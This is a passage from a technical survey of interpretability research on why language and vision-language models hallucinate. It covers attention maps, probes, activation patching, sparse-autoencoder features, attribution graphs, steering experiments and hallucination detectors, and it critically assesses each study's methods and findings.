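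The other categories also need caution. The test for locating the target is lenient because it ignores attention to more distant lines, and heads that favoured one of the three lines at random would pass it a third of the time. Each classifier error puts a miss in the wrong column. Because all heads add to the same residual stream, heads outside the top five, rather than a later layer, may have outweighed an answer counted as "lost later".

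### Attention to the wrong letter

The pattern is different for false alarms on lures. In 91% to 96% of them, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target. An investigator with only the attention log would conclude that the model attended to the wrong letter, which is true but doesn't fully explain the error. The heads seem to attend to earlier occurrences of the current letter, which on a lure trial means the lure. The model could still answer correctly if it used the fact that the letter was three positions back rather than two.

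The residual stream at the current letter contained information about the distance. Gong trained a probe on it to tell matches from lures. At the best of nine depths, the probe had a median AUROC of 1.00 at N = 2 and 0.98 at N = 3, while the models' own preference for "match" over "no match" reached only 0.63 and 0.58. The probe also correctly classified a median of 95% and 86% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the models could use the information.

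Gong then compared two interventions. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. The second intervention blurred the identity of every earlier letter except the target by halving, at every layer, each vector's component in the 19 directions that distinguish the 20 possible letters. This raised $d'$ by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, and removing the target's letter identity instead lowered $d'$ by 1.54. Gong concludes that the models are limited in reading items out, not in locating them.

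The blurring is not specific enough to support that conclusion. The heads compute their keys from the blurred vectors, so a blurred lure should also attract less attention, and some of the gain may come from better-directed attention. Almost all of the gain also came from fewer false alarms. Their median rate fell from 0.23 to 0.09 at N = 2 and 3, while the hit rate rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. (The study reset the decision threshold after each change, and another threshold would have divided the gain differently between false alarms and hits.) The evidence that models attend to the target and still err comes from misses, which hardly changed. The intervention does show that competing content causes many of the errors, but not whether it acts through attention or after it.

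### When the attention map must contain the error

Gong also proves that in a very small model, one with a single attention layer and nothing after it except a linear decision, the comparison has to happen in the attention weights. The reason is simple. If the weights stay fixed, the current letter $x$ and the target letter $y$ each add their own amount to the score, which is then $f(x) + g(y)$. For any two letters $b$ and $k$,

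$$[f(b)+g(b)] + [f(k)+g(k)] = [f(b)+g(k)] + [f(k)+g(b)].$$

The left side adds the scores of two matches, and the right side adds the scores of two non-matches. Matches therefore can't score higher on average than non-matches, and only weights that change with the letters can separate the two cases. When Gong fixed the attention of 720 trained one-layer models on the current and target positions, $d'$ stayed within 0.07 of zero for every N.

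A second layer removes this restriction. The first layer can copy the target letter to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters there. Two-layer models with learned position codes had a $d'$ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N, with no decline. With this extra step, the copying can succeed while the comparison fails, and a map of the copying head's attention won't show the failure. All the pretrained models in the study have at least six layers.

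### Facts that a model locates but does not report

Long documents produce similar errors. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports that a model's accuracy is higher when the relevant passage is near the beginning or end of the context than when it is in the middle. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examines whether models fail to find such passages or find them and still answer wrongly.

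The researchers used two tasks. In one, the prompt lists 100 key-value pairs of random identifiers and asks for the value of a given key. In the other, it supplies 30 documents, only one of which answers the question. For each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Gemma model, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the position of the right pair or document from the vector at the last token. No pair or document appeared in both the training and test data.

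With the identifiers, the probe on at least one layer always picked out the right pair almost perfectly, even when the model gave the wrong value or replied that the information wasn't there. Since only attention moves information between positions, some head must have brought information about the location to the last token, but not necessarily the value. In the library case, a comparable probe might show that the last vector encodes "second sentence", which doesn't mean that it also encodes the year 1954. Lu and colleagues point out that knowing where a document is differs from being able to cite from it.

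The result for the documents is weaker evidence. The best probe was more accurate than the model's answers at every position, but picking one document out of 30 and extracting an answer from it are different tasks and may differ in difficulty. Lu and colleagues also found, in prompts with 35 to 50 documents, that the model answered less accurately at positions where the probe peaked in a later layer. They take this to mean that finding the document in an earlier layer helps. But they compared positions rather than individual questions, so whatever makes the middle of a prompt difficult could cause both the late peak and the wrong answers.

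*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) directly tests whether models use information that researchers can read from their vectors. The task is to count several needles in a text. At the last token before the answer, some heads correctly concentrate their attention on the needles. The researchers also fitted directions in the vectors that track how many needles the model has read so far. When they pushed the vector at the last needle along one of these directions, the model's answer didn't reliably rise or fall as intended. They tried this on only ten prompts per model, so they may have missed a modest effect.

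*MMLongCite* uses citations to study the same gap in long documents with images. It compares the share of the evidence that received high attention with how well the model cited that evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well when both measures were high, but its accuracy was 38.89% when it attended to the evidence and cited it poorly. The 3B version often answered wrongly even when it had attended to the right material and cited it, which suggests a failure of comprehension. Citation is an indirect measure of use, though, because a model can draw on a page without citing it.

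### Marked evidence in images

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token, so attention can be compared with regions that people have marked. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using questions for which annotators had drawn boxes around the evidence. In every model family they plotted, the deeper layers attended much more to the boxed evidence than to the rest of the image, whether the answer was right or wrong.

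In one case from Liu and colleagues, the model hallucinates even though its deep layers attend to the right part of the image. Its answer connects "Logitech" with "nano receiver", which the image doesn't support. The researchers suggest that the two terms often occur together in training text and that this association outweighed the image.

They measured how well a layer locates evidence with an AUROC calculated over patches instead of answers. This is the chance that a random patch inside the marked region gets more attention than a random patch outside it. On the sample used to select layers, the average layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.84 and the best four scored 0.92. For Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.80. On four sets of questions about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text, maps built from the selected layers scored 0.79 to 0.85 across six models.

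These scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the curves that do are averages. If the model had missed the evidence in a third of its errors, the average for wrong answers could still be well above the background average. The marked region may also attract attention for any question, for example because it contains the largest text. Asking a different question about the same image would test this.

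The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, visual evidence augmentation, uses the model's attention to edit the image:

1. Run the model for one token and average the attention of the best 10% of layers over the image.
2. Replace isolated patches that receive more than ten times as much attention as any neighbour, then smooth the map.
3. Multiply the brightness of each pixel by $0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde e$, where $\tilde e$ is the smoothed attention there, so that regions with little attention turn darker.
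4. Ask the question again with the edited image.

Exact-match accuracy rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models, with gains between 3.6 and 11.1. Extracting attention from the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so their images were edited using the attention of Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. One of these four, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, had the largest gain. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

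The second prompt also added an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. This instruction alone could raise exact-match scores when the answer is text in the image. A control prompt that asked models to focus on the relevant evidence brought almost no gain, but it lacked this instruction. The remedy therefore shows that attention maps can help locate useful regions. It is weaker evidence that the models had already extracted the right content and failed to use it, because darkening the surroundings also removes distractions.

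### Errors without a preference for the evidence

*Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from its attention analysis. Its benchmark has visual puzzles, such as mental rotation and paper folding, with four or six answer options drawn in the image. People averaged 80%, while the best models scored below 50%. On 200 items, the researchers measured the average share of attention the model gave each option while writing its reasoning.

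Attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. On correct answers, the correct option received 0.24 of the attention and the others averaged 0.16. On wrong answers, the chosen option received 0.18 and the correct one 0.17, a difference well within chance. The chosen option stood out only when it was correct, so attention didn't simply follow the model's choice. Correcting for patches that attract attention regardless of the question raised the correlation to 0.41.

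Sinha and colleagues conclude in their main text that models locate the relevant information but fail to reason over it. Their data don't show that the models located it when they answered wrongly, since the correct option then got about as little attention as the distractors got when the models answered correctly. In their appendix, they instead attribute the errors to misallocated attention, which fits the data better. It is also possible that a model that can't solve the puzzle doesn't favor any option, so the even attention may result from the failure rather than cause it.

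The accuracy figures raise further doubts. Of the 200 answers, 87 (43.5%) were correct, but no open-weight model in the main results averages more than 29%. Accuracy was 35.7% in the quarter of items with the most attention to the correct option, although a positive correlation would normally put this group above the overall rate.

Part of the conflict with *Seeing but Not Believing* may come from the choice of layer. Sinha and colleagues averaged all heads in the final layer. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, a method using final-layer attention located the evidence with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.75, and none of the layers they selected for the models they list was the final one. A final-layer average could therefore be spread across the options even if attention in a middle layer was concentrated on the right one. The tasks also differ. Reading a total from a receipt mostly requires finding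 it, while in a folding puzzle the model can't identify which option to attend to until it has worked out the answer.

*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) tests whether such attention matters for the answer. Each prompt contains four worked examples with pictures of coloured shapes, one of which is the odd one out. The model must infer from the labels whether the task concerns colour or shape, then apply the rule to a new picture. In the middle layers, attention from the example labels peaked on the correct object, again whether or not the final answer was right. The last token of the new question attended to the examples only in later layers.

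They then made attention uniform across all image tokens. Accuracy fell from 69% to 45% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the same as without any examples, and from 73% to 51% in Gemma-3-12B. Much of the benefit of the examples therefore depended on accurate attention to the images, though such attention didn't guarantee a right answer. However, the change affected the new picture as well as the examples. In Gemma-3-27B, accuracy fell to zero, which suggests that the intervention broke the model's normal operation.

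Failing to attend to the evidence seems to explain some errors. In one case from Wang and Li, the model recognised that the task was about shape but attended to the wrong region of the picture and answered "square" instead of "star". People make comparable mistakes. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tracked the eye movements of people answering questions about photographs. When asked about a bag to the left of a girl in jeans, people who answered correctly looked at the jeans, the girl and the bag, while those who answered incorrectly looked at a conspicuous skirt.

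Answering that question requires several pieces of evidence, and attention to the bag alone would not show whether someone had found the right girl. Chen and colleagues therefore score attention separately for each reasoning step. They subtract the attention map's mean, divide by its standard deviation and average the result inside each relevant box, so a score of 1 means attention one standard deviation above the mean. The same method could show at which step a model attended to the wrong part of the image.

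### Which record exposes which misreading

For the library question, the possible errors leave different traces in the heads that matter for the answer:

| Error | Attention of the relevant heads | Their contribution to the scores | Later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't attend to the evidence | Little on either date | Little support for 1954 | Another source, such as memory, may supply 1931 |
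| It attends to a competing item | Mostly on "1931" | Favours 1931 | 1931 usually keeps its lead |
| It extracts the wrong content | Mostly on "1954" | Favours 1931 | 1931 usually keeps its lead |
| It loses the right content | Mostly on "1954" | Favours 1954 | 1931 overtakes 1954 |

An attention map can expose the errors in the first two rows if the investigator has tested which heads carry the task. It can't distinguish the errors in the last two rows from each other or from a correct answer. That requires examining the heads' outputs and the later layers. In the letter task, errors in the last two rows made up about 84% of misses in the median model at N = 2, but only about a third in Qwen2.5-14B. An investigator therefore can't assume that the attention map will be enough, or that it will be useless.

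Heads that attend mostly to the wrong date, "1931", when the model gets the answer wrong may also do so when it correctly answers 1954, so the two kinds of run need to be compared. If the heads do this only in the runs that go wrong, misdirected attention becomes a plausible cause, and the next test would be to patch those heads' attention.

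## Interventions on the parts that appear to cause hallucination

Heads that attend to the wrong date only in failed runs may cause the error, or their attention may be a side effect of an earlier problem. Interventions such as patching can help distinguish these possibilities.

### Patching a hallucinating run

To study a hallucination by patching, an investigator compares a truthful run with a hallucinating one. Suppose that for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", one run favours Canberra and the other Sydney. The investigator tracks the gap between the two answers,

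$$g = \log\frac{p(\text{Sydney})}{p(\text{Canberra})},$$

which equals the difference between their scores before the softmax. A positive gap means that the model prefers Sydney.

Suppose the gap is −2 in the truthful run and 1 in the hallucinating run. The investigator then repeats the hallucinating run, replacing one head's output at the last token with that head's output from the truthful run, and the gap falls to −0.5.

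Exchanging this head's output alone closed 1.5 points of the 3-point gap between the two runs. Repeating the exchange for every head and feed-forward block shows which ones affect the gap.

The investigator can also patch a component's value from the hallucinating run into the truthful one. This tests whether the correct answer depends on the component, whereas patching in the other direction tests whether the component can repair a wrong answer. The results can differ. If either of two heads can supply "Canberra" on its own, restoring one repairs the hallucinating run, but damaging one leaves the truthful run intact because the other still supplies the answer.

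When a model answers "Sydney", there is no truthful run of that exact prompt to patch from, so the investigator has to change the input to get one. The patched value then carries over everything that the change affected, which may include more than the cause of the error.

### Failures to recall and failures to select

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, used patching to study which step of factual recall fails when a model hallucinates. This is a different group from the one that reversed a memory head in the experiments on capitals. Earlier work had found that recall has two steps. Feed-forward blocks in the lower layers first build up information about the subject at its last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the attribute that the prompt asks for and bring it to the end of the prompt.

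Researchers gave three models about 80,000 prompts that each ask for one fact. For every wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. If the true answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they assumed the model had retrieved it, and they classified the error as a failure of answer extraction. Otherwise, they classified it as a failure of knowledge enrichment.

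| Model | Accuracy | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia (6.9 billion) | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

By this measure, Llama-2 had retrieved the right answer in most cases where it answered wrongly. But the criterion is lenient, because the right answer only has to rank in the top 1%, or 320 tokens, in one of the model's 32 layers. If its rank were random and independent at each layer, it would do so in 27% of cases. Ranks in neighbouring layers are probably similar, which lowers this figure, but the model could still have lacked the answer in some of the supposed extraction failures.

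Yu and colleagues got a truthful run by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings and keeping the noise that made the model favour the true answer. Their stated cutoff, a log-ratio below 1, would also admit runs in which the wrong answer is up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one. They then exchanged one internal value at a time between the runs. In the numbered steps, a value from the hallucinating run goes into the noisy run, but the explanation that follows describes the reverse, so it is unclear whether the reported effects measure repair or damage.

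In either case, the components with the largest effects on enrichment failures were mostly feed-forward blocks in the lower layers, at the subject, while those with the largest effects on extraction failures were mostly attention outputs in the upper layers, at the last token. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, because patching measures the effect on the final answer and doesn't depend on the logit lens. However, the truthful runs are somewhat artificial, because noise that happens to make the model answer "Canberra" may not reproduce how it normally recalls a capital.

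Noise also corrects extraction failures more easily than enrichment failures. On average, 45% of the noise samples failed to make the model prefer the true answer in extraction failures, compared with 86% in enrichment failures. This makes sense if the right answer is already present in extraction failures and only needs to score higher than a competing answer. Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but in their table the average entropy, which rises with uncertainty, is lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76). Output uncertainty is therefore not a reliable way to tell the two apart.

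They then fine-tuned the models on questions they had answered wrongly. In addition to the usual training objective, they rewarded a high score for the true answer in the feed-forward readouts, and a high score relative to the wrong answer in the attention readouts. On reworded versions of the same questions, accuracy was 3.7 to 11.2 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests these components are good places to store a correction. But the method needs the right answer in advance, so it can't repair an error that nobody has noticed.

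### Features that respond to known and unknown names

A head or feed-forward block usually does many unrelated things, so researchers also look for smaller units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j\, d_j.$$

Each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and its activation $a_j$ is zero for most inputs. Training balances reconstruction accuracy against the number of active features. Researchers name a feature by examining the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation.

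Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used such features to study whether models have an internal signal for which entities they can recall facts about. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for several facts about each of a set of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

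Ferrando and colleagues computed how much more often each feature was active at the last token of known entities than of unknown ones, and vice versa. The features that best separated the two groups across all four categories were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguished *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*. They also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown entities were more active on these, as expected.

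To test for causes, they added a multiple $\alpha$ of a feature's direction to the residual stream, which is known as steering:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

Researchers strengthened each feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's question. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities in each category, and also made it decline to give LeBron James's birthplace. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly. In one case, the model had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but gave August 1, 1994 after the feature was strengthened. Removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream made refusals much rarer. The effects were similar but weaker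 in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These interventions were strong, since the added vector was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Steering changed only whether the model answered, by making it invent a date or withhold one, and neither outcome corrects a false answer.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that these features affect attention. By patching values from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones, they identified heads in the upper layers that move facts from the entity's name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered their attention to the name, even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature raised it. So if an attention log shows that these heads attend little to a name, one possible reason is that an earlier step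 in the model classed the entity as unknown. The attention log alone doesn't reveal that step.

A feature for familiar names can't show whether the model knows the fact a user asks for. The model may recognize a famous person's name and still get their birthplace wrong. Ferrando and colleagues therefore searched separately for features that distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the chat model answers. The best one in an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown".

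### Attribution graphs and the default refusal

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model produces one output token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic builds one. They first train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks, made of sparse features that each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of all later blocks. On prompts that an 18-layer test model got right with less than 80% confidence, the largest substitute gave the same next token as the model 50% of the time.

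For a single prompt, they then add whatever the substitute gets wrong as fixed error terms, so that the result matches the original exactly. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation at their recorded values. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ the weight of its connection to feature $t$, its contribution is

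$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

and the contributions to $t$ add up to its total input. For example, if "Australia" contributes 3 to a feature for capital cities, "capital" contributes 4 and another feature contributes −2, the total is 5. A full graph may have millions of such connections, so the researchers keep only the most influential parts. Typically this removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour.

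The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute model may reach the same output in a different way. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues inhibit or strengthen groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They mostly do, but the tests are coarse because the researchers change several features at once and generally report results for the layer where the effect is largest. The predictions were fairly accurate a few layers after the change and much less accurate many layers later.

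In a companion study, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a mechanism that resembles the entity features in Gemma. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default and leads the model to apologise. When a question contains a name the model knows, "known entity" features suppress this group. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked the same about the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin", because nothing suppresses the default. When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

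The mechanism may also explain a hallucination that occurred without any intervention. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were active, although less than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model refused to answer. The features may have responded to Karpathy's name and suppressed the refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him.

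This explains why the model answered at all. Its choice of that particular paper is a separate question about recall, the kind Yu and colleagues studied. A factual hallucination in a chat model can thus involve failing both to retrieve the fact and to recognise that it is missing.

The account of the default refusal is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations, which suggests that other parts of the model contribute.

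### What the graphs leave out

Because the graphs hold attention weights fixed, they show what information the heads moved but not why the heads attended to particular tokens. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the output "Sally". It omits the important step, which is that a head attended to "Sally" because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, where the graph traced the answer "B" back to the label of the correct option but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. They write that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

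The graph probably can't explain why a model misreads a document, because it treats the attention weights as given. If a passage says the new library opened in 1954 but also mentions 1931, and the model answers 1931, the graph would probably trace the answer to the token "1931" in the passage. It wouldn't show why the heads attended to that date and not to 1954.

An attention head's score for a pair of positions is the product of a query and a key, so in principle it can also be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In the library case, a feature for "new" at the question's last token might combine with a feature for "belongs to the new library" at the token "1954". Ameisen and colleagues propose this for future work but point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. With about a hundred active features at each position, one score has about 10,000 parts.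 The relevant behaviour may also be spread over several heads.

The steering experiments on known names answer this kind of question in one case, by showing that changing a feature at a name changes how much later heads attend to that name. The experiments required a specific hypothesis about which feature mattered, whereas a graph is supposed to help investigators who don't have a hypothesis yet.

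Graphs also normally show only active features. This makes hallucinations harder to explain, because the cause may be that a "can't answer" feature was inactive. Anthropic's researchers found this feature by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Without a suitable comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features. Finally, the error terms have no inputs, so paths can't be traced back past them. For a request in scrambled capital letters, nearly everything at the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers couldn't trace the origin of the model's refusal.

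### Heads that follow a false premise about an image

In vision-language models, a supplied statement can also conflict with other evidence when a question assumes something that the image contradicts. For example, a user might ask about the dog on a sofa when the picture shows a cat. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) patched individual heads in five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to find which heads make the model accept the false premise.

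Jiang and colleagues' truthful run uses the same image with a neutral question. This is a cleaner comparison than random noise because the two runs differ only in the wording of the question. For each head, they put its output from the neutral run into the misleading run and measured how far the log-probability gap between the false answer and the true one fell, averaged over 256 examples. If the gap falls, the head's original output was making the false answer more likely relative to the true one, and they call it a driving head. If the gap rises, the original output was making the false answer relatively less likely.

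Driving and resisting heads both appeared in all five models, mainly in the middle and deep layers. The driving heads' combined effect was about 1.5 times that of the resisting heads. Resistance was more concentrated, with the five strongest resisting heads accounting for 27% of it, compared with 14% of the driving effect for the five strongest driving heads.

To check these roles, they zeroed the outputs of selected heads while the models answered 500 new questions. Zeroing driving heads reduced hallucinations, and zeroing resisting heads increased them. Zeroing the same number of random heads changed little. This is good evidence that the choice of heads mattered, though drawing the random heads from the same layers would have been a stricter control.

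Zeroing driving heads on every question could also harm ordinary answers, so Jiang and colleagues built a version that intervenes only when a probe detects a conflict. The table shows hallucination rates on questions about objects and accuracy on neutral questions.

| Model | Hallucinations, unchanged | Driving heads always zeroed | Zeroed if the probe detects a conflict | Neutral-question accuracy, unchanged → with probe |
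|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 78.2% → 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% | 25.9% | 26.4% | 74.7% → 74.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% | 42.9% | 46.8% | 73.5% → 68.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% | 66.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% → 56.9% |

The driving heads were identified using questions about objects, but zeroing them also reduced hallucinations about attributes and relations, and reduced hallucinations on a second benchmark. The heads therefore seem to contribute to a general tendency to accept the premise of a question.

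A lower hallucination rate here means only that fewer answers followed the false premise; the other answers were not necessarily good. Jiang and colleagues also had a language model rate answer quality from 0 to 4. With the conditional method, the average rating fell by 0.07 to 0.20 in four models and stayed the same in the fifth. Some of the reduction in hallucination may therefore have come with vaguer or otherwise worse answers.

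Setting an attention head's output to zero can show that the head contributes to a hallucination, but not how. The intervention removes both the head's choice of tokens and the content it copies from them, so the result would be the same whether the head attended to the wrong tokens or extracted the wrong content from the right ones.

### Steering along a detector's direction

Two studies from 2026 pushed a layer's vectors in the direction that a hallucination-detecting probe associates with true answers, and found little or no benefit.

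In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. For each model, they computed the difference between the average vectors for hallucinated and correct answers at the layer where a probe worked best. They added this difference to the residual stream only at the last token before the answer, at six strengths between −3 and 3 standard deviations. This steering corrected 0% of the wrong answers in all 42 combinations of model and strength.

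An exact zero is surprising because, at the reported accuracies, the seven models gave roughly 2,400 wrong answers, and almost any disturbance should correct a few that were close calls. The result was also 0% when the models chose their words partly at random, even though a second random draw should sometimes give a correct answer. The intervention may have hardly affected the output, or the study may have applied or scored it incorrectly. It would help to know what share of answers changed at all, and to test a direction that reliably changes some other behaviour. Roy and colleagues say that the result applies to steering at a single layer and position, and they did not test patching or the removal of heads.

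*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence because the researchers compared their intervention with random ones. They studied three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of medical questions. Their probes detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. The researchers then steered the neurons (single units inside a feed-forward block) most associated with hallucination, and two broader directions that separate hallucinated answers from correct ones.

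Steering the selected neurons changed the output by an average of 0.012 on the study's measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042 (95% confidence interval −0.0002 to 0.0096), so it may be zero. Stronger steering didn't reliably make correct answers more or less likely. Targeted steering had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

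Some of these comparisons were too small to detect a modest effect. Llama hallucinated on only 89 examples in one dataset, leaving about 18 in the 20% of the data held out for testing. Random neurons are also an imperfect control, because they may carry the same signal as the selected ones. Vankadaru and colleagues found that in one model, 500 random neurons detected hallucinations almost as well as the best selection, with an AUROC of 0.807 compared with 0.808. Steering either set may therefore have a similar effect. Neither intervention changed the output much, and that is more informative than the difference between their effects.

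### Why some interventions work and others fail

These results conflict less than they seem to because the interventions do different things. Patching in a value from a truthful run can add information about the right answer to that question. Zeroing a head that drives hallucination removes an influence that competes with the correct evidence, which is still available from the image. Steering along a probe's direction adds the same vector for every question.

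Two questions about Australia show why this matters. For "What is the capital?", the right answer is Canberra and the tempting wrong one is Sydney. For "What is the largest city?", it is the other way round. If the investigator adds a fixed vector $v$ after the last layer, the score of Canberra relative to Sydney changes by

$$v\cdot(w_{\text{Canberra}} - w_{\text{Sydney}})$$

in both cases (ignoring normalisation). Any vector that helps with one question hurts with the other. At an earlier layer, the remaining layers could turn the same vector into different effects on the two questions, for example by making the model attend more closely to the word "capital". But nothing guarantees that a direction chosen for detection does this. A probe's direction may simply reflect how obscure a question is, and making an obscure question look familiar inside the model doesn't supply the missing fact.

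Refusing is easier to control because the same response suits every question the model can't answer. This probably helps explain why a single feature could switch refusals on in Gemma. A fixed intervention might also work where many errors have something in common. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier method, inference-time intervention, that steers models towards true answers to improve accuracy on TruthfulQA. A general shift away from common misconceptions could help with many of the benchmark's questions at once.

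The position of the change also matters. A change at the last token comes too late to repair retrieval if the lower layers failed to retrieve a fact at the subject's tokens. In the one instruction-tuned model that Roy and colleagues tested, the steered layer was 85% of the way through the network, which left few later layers to act on the change. The strengths of the interventions are also hard to compare across studies. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors twice as long as the original ones, whereas a shift of three standard deviations along a probe's direction may be far smaller.

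To compare the two methods directly, researchers could try patching on the same errors that steering failed to correct. If a value from a truthful run restored the right answer, the problem would be the steering direction or where they applied it. If patches worked only when they copied the answer from a prompt that already contained it, the model would probably lack the fact, and an internal intervention could at most make it refuse to answer.

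## Detectors trained on attention logs and layer states

Detecting a hallucination is easier than intervening to correct it. A detector only needs a pattern in the internal records that tends to differ between hallucinated and correct answers, so it can work without locating the component that caused the error. Researchers look for such patterns by training classifiers on examples.

### The usual recipe

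Most of these detectors come from the same five steps.

1. Give a model many questions or documents, and store its attention weights or layer states while it answers.
2. Label each answer, or each passage within it, as hallucinated or correct. Usually another language model does this by comparing the answer with a reference answer or the source text.
3. Turn each log into a fixed list of numbers, called features. A longer text has a larger attention map, and a simple classifier needs the same number of inputs every time.
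4. Fit a classifier, most often logistic regression. It gives each answer a score

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}},$$

where $z$ is the list of features. Training chooses the coefficients $w$ and the offset $b$ so that hallucinated answers tend to get high scores and correct ones low scores.

5. Compute the AUROC on answers that the training data did not include. Testing on a different dataset or a different model is harder.

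The classifier learns to reproduce the labels, including any mistakes in them. Beyond that, the detectors differ mainly in their features.

### Attention to the document and to the answer so far

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the hypothesis that a model attends less to the supplied text, and more to its own recent words, when it makes something up. For every head and every new token, they compute a lookback ratio,

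$$\text{LR} = \frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}} + \bar A_{\text{new}}}.$$

Here $\bar A_{\text{context}}$ is the head's average attention weight on context tokens, and $\bar A_{\text{new}}$ is its average weight on tokens the model has already generated. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so each new token yields 1,024 ratios. The detector averages each head's ratio over a passage and passes the averages to a logistic regression.

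The ratio also depends on the length of the answer, because the formula uses averages per token. Suppose the prompt in the library case has 100 tokens and receives 60% of a head's attention, while the answer so far receives 40%. When the answer has four tokens, the averages are 0.006 and 0.1, and the ratio is about 0.06. When it has 40 tokens, with the same split of attention, the ratio is about 0.38. A classifier could therefore partly learn where in an answer hallucinations tend to occur. The ratio can also be high because the head attends to a sink at the start of the prompt, whether or not it uses the passage.

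Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on Llama-2-7B-Chat's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions about supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages. It judged about half of the summaries and two-thirds of the answers correct, and agreed with human judgement on 97% of a sample of 70 summaries. For comparison, the researchers trained similar classifiers on the model's layer states. The table gives AUROCs for the lookback ratios and for the vectors at layer 28 of 32.

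| Features | Trained on | Marked passages, same task | Marked passages, other task | Eight-token windows, same task | Eight-token windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Layer 28 | Questions | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
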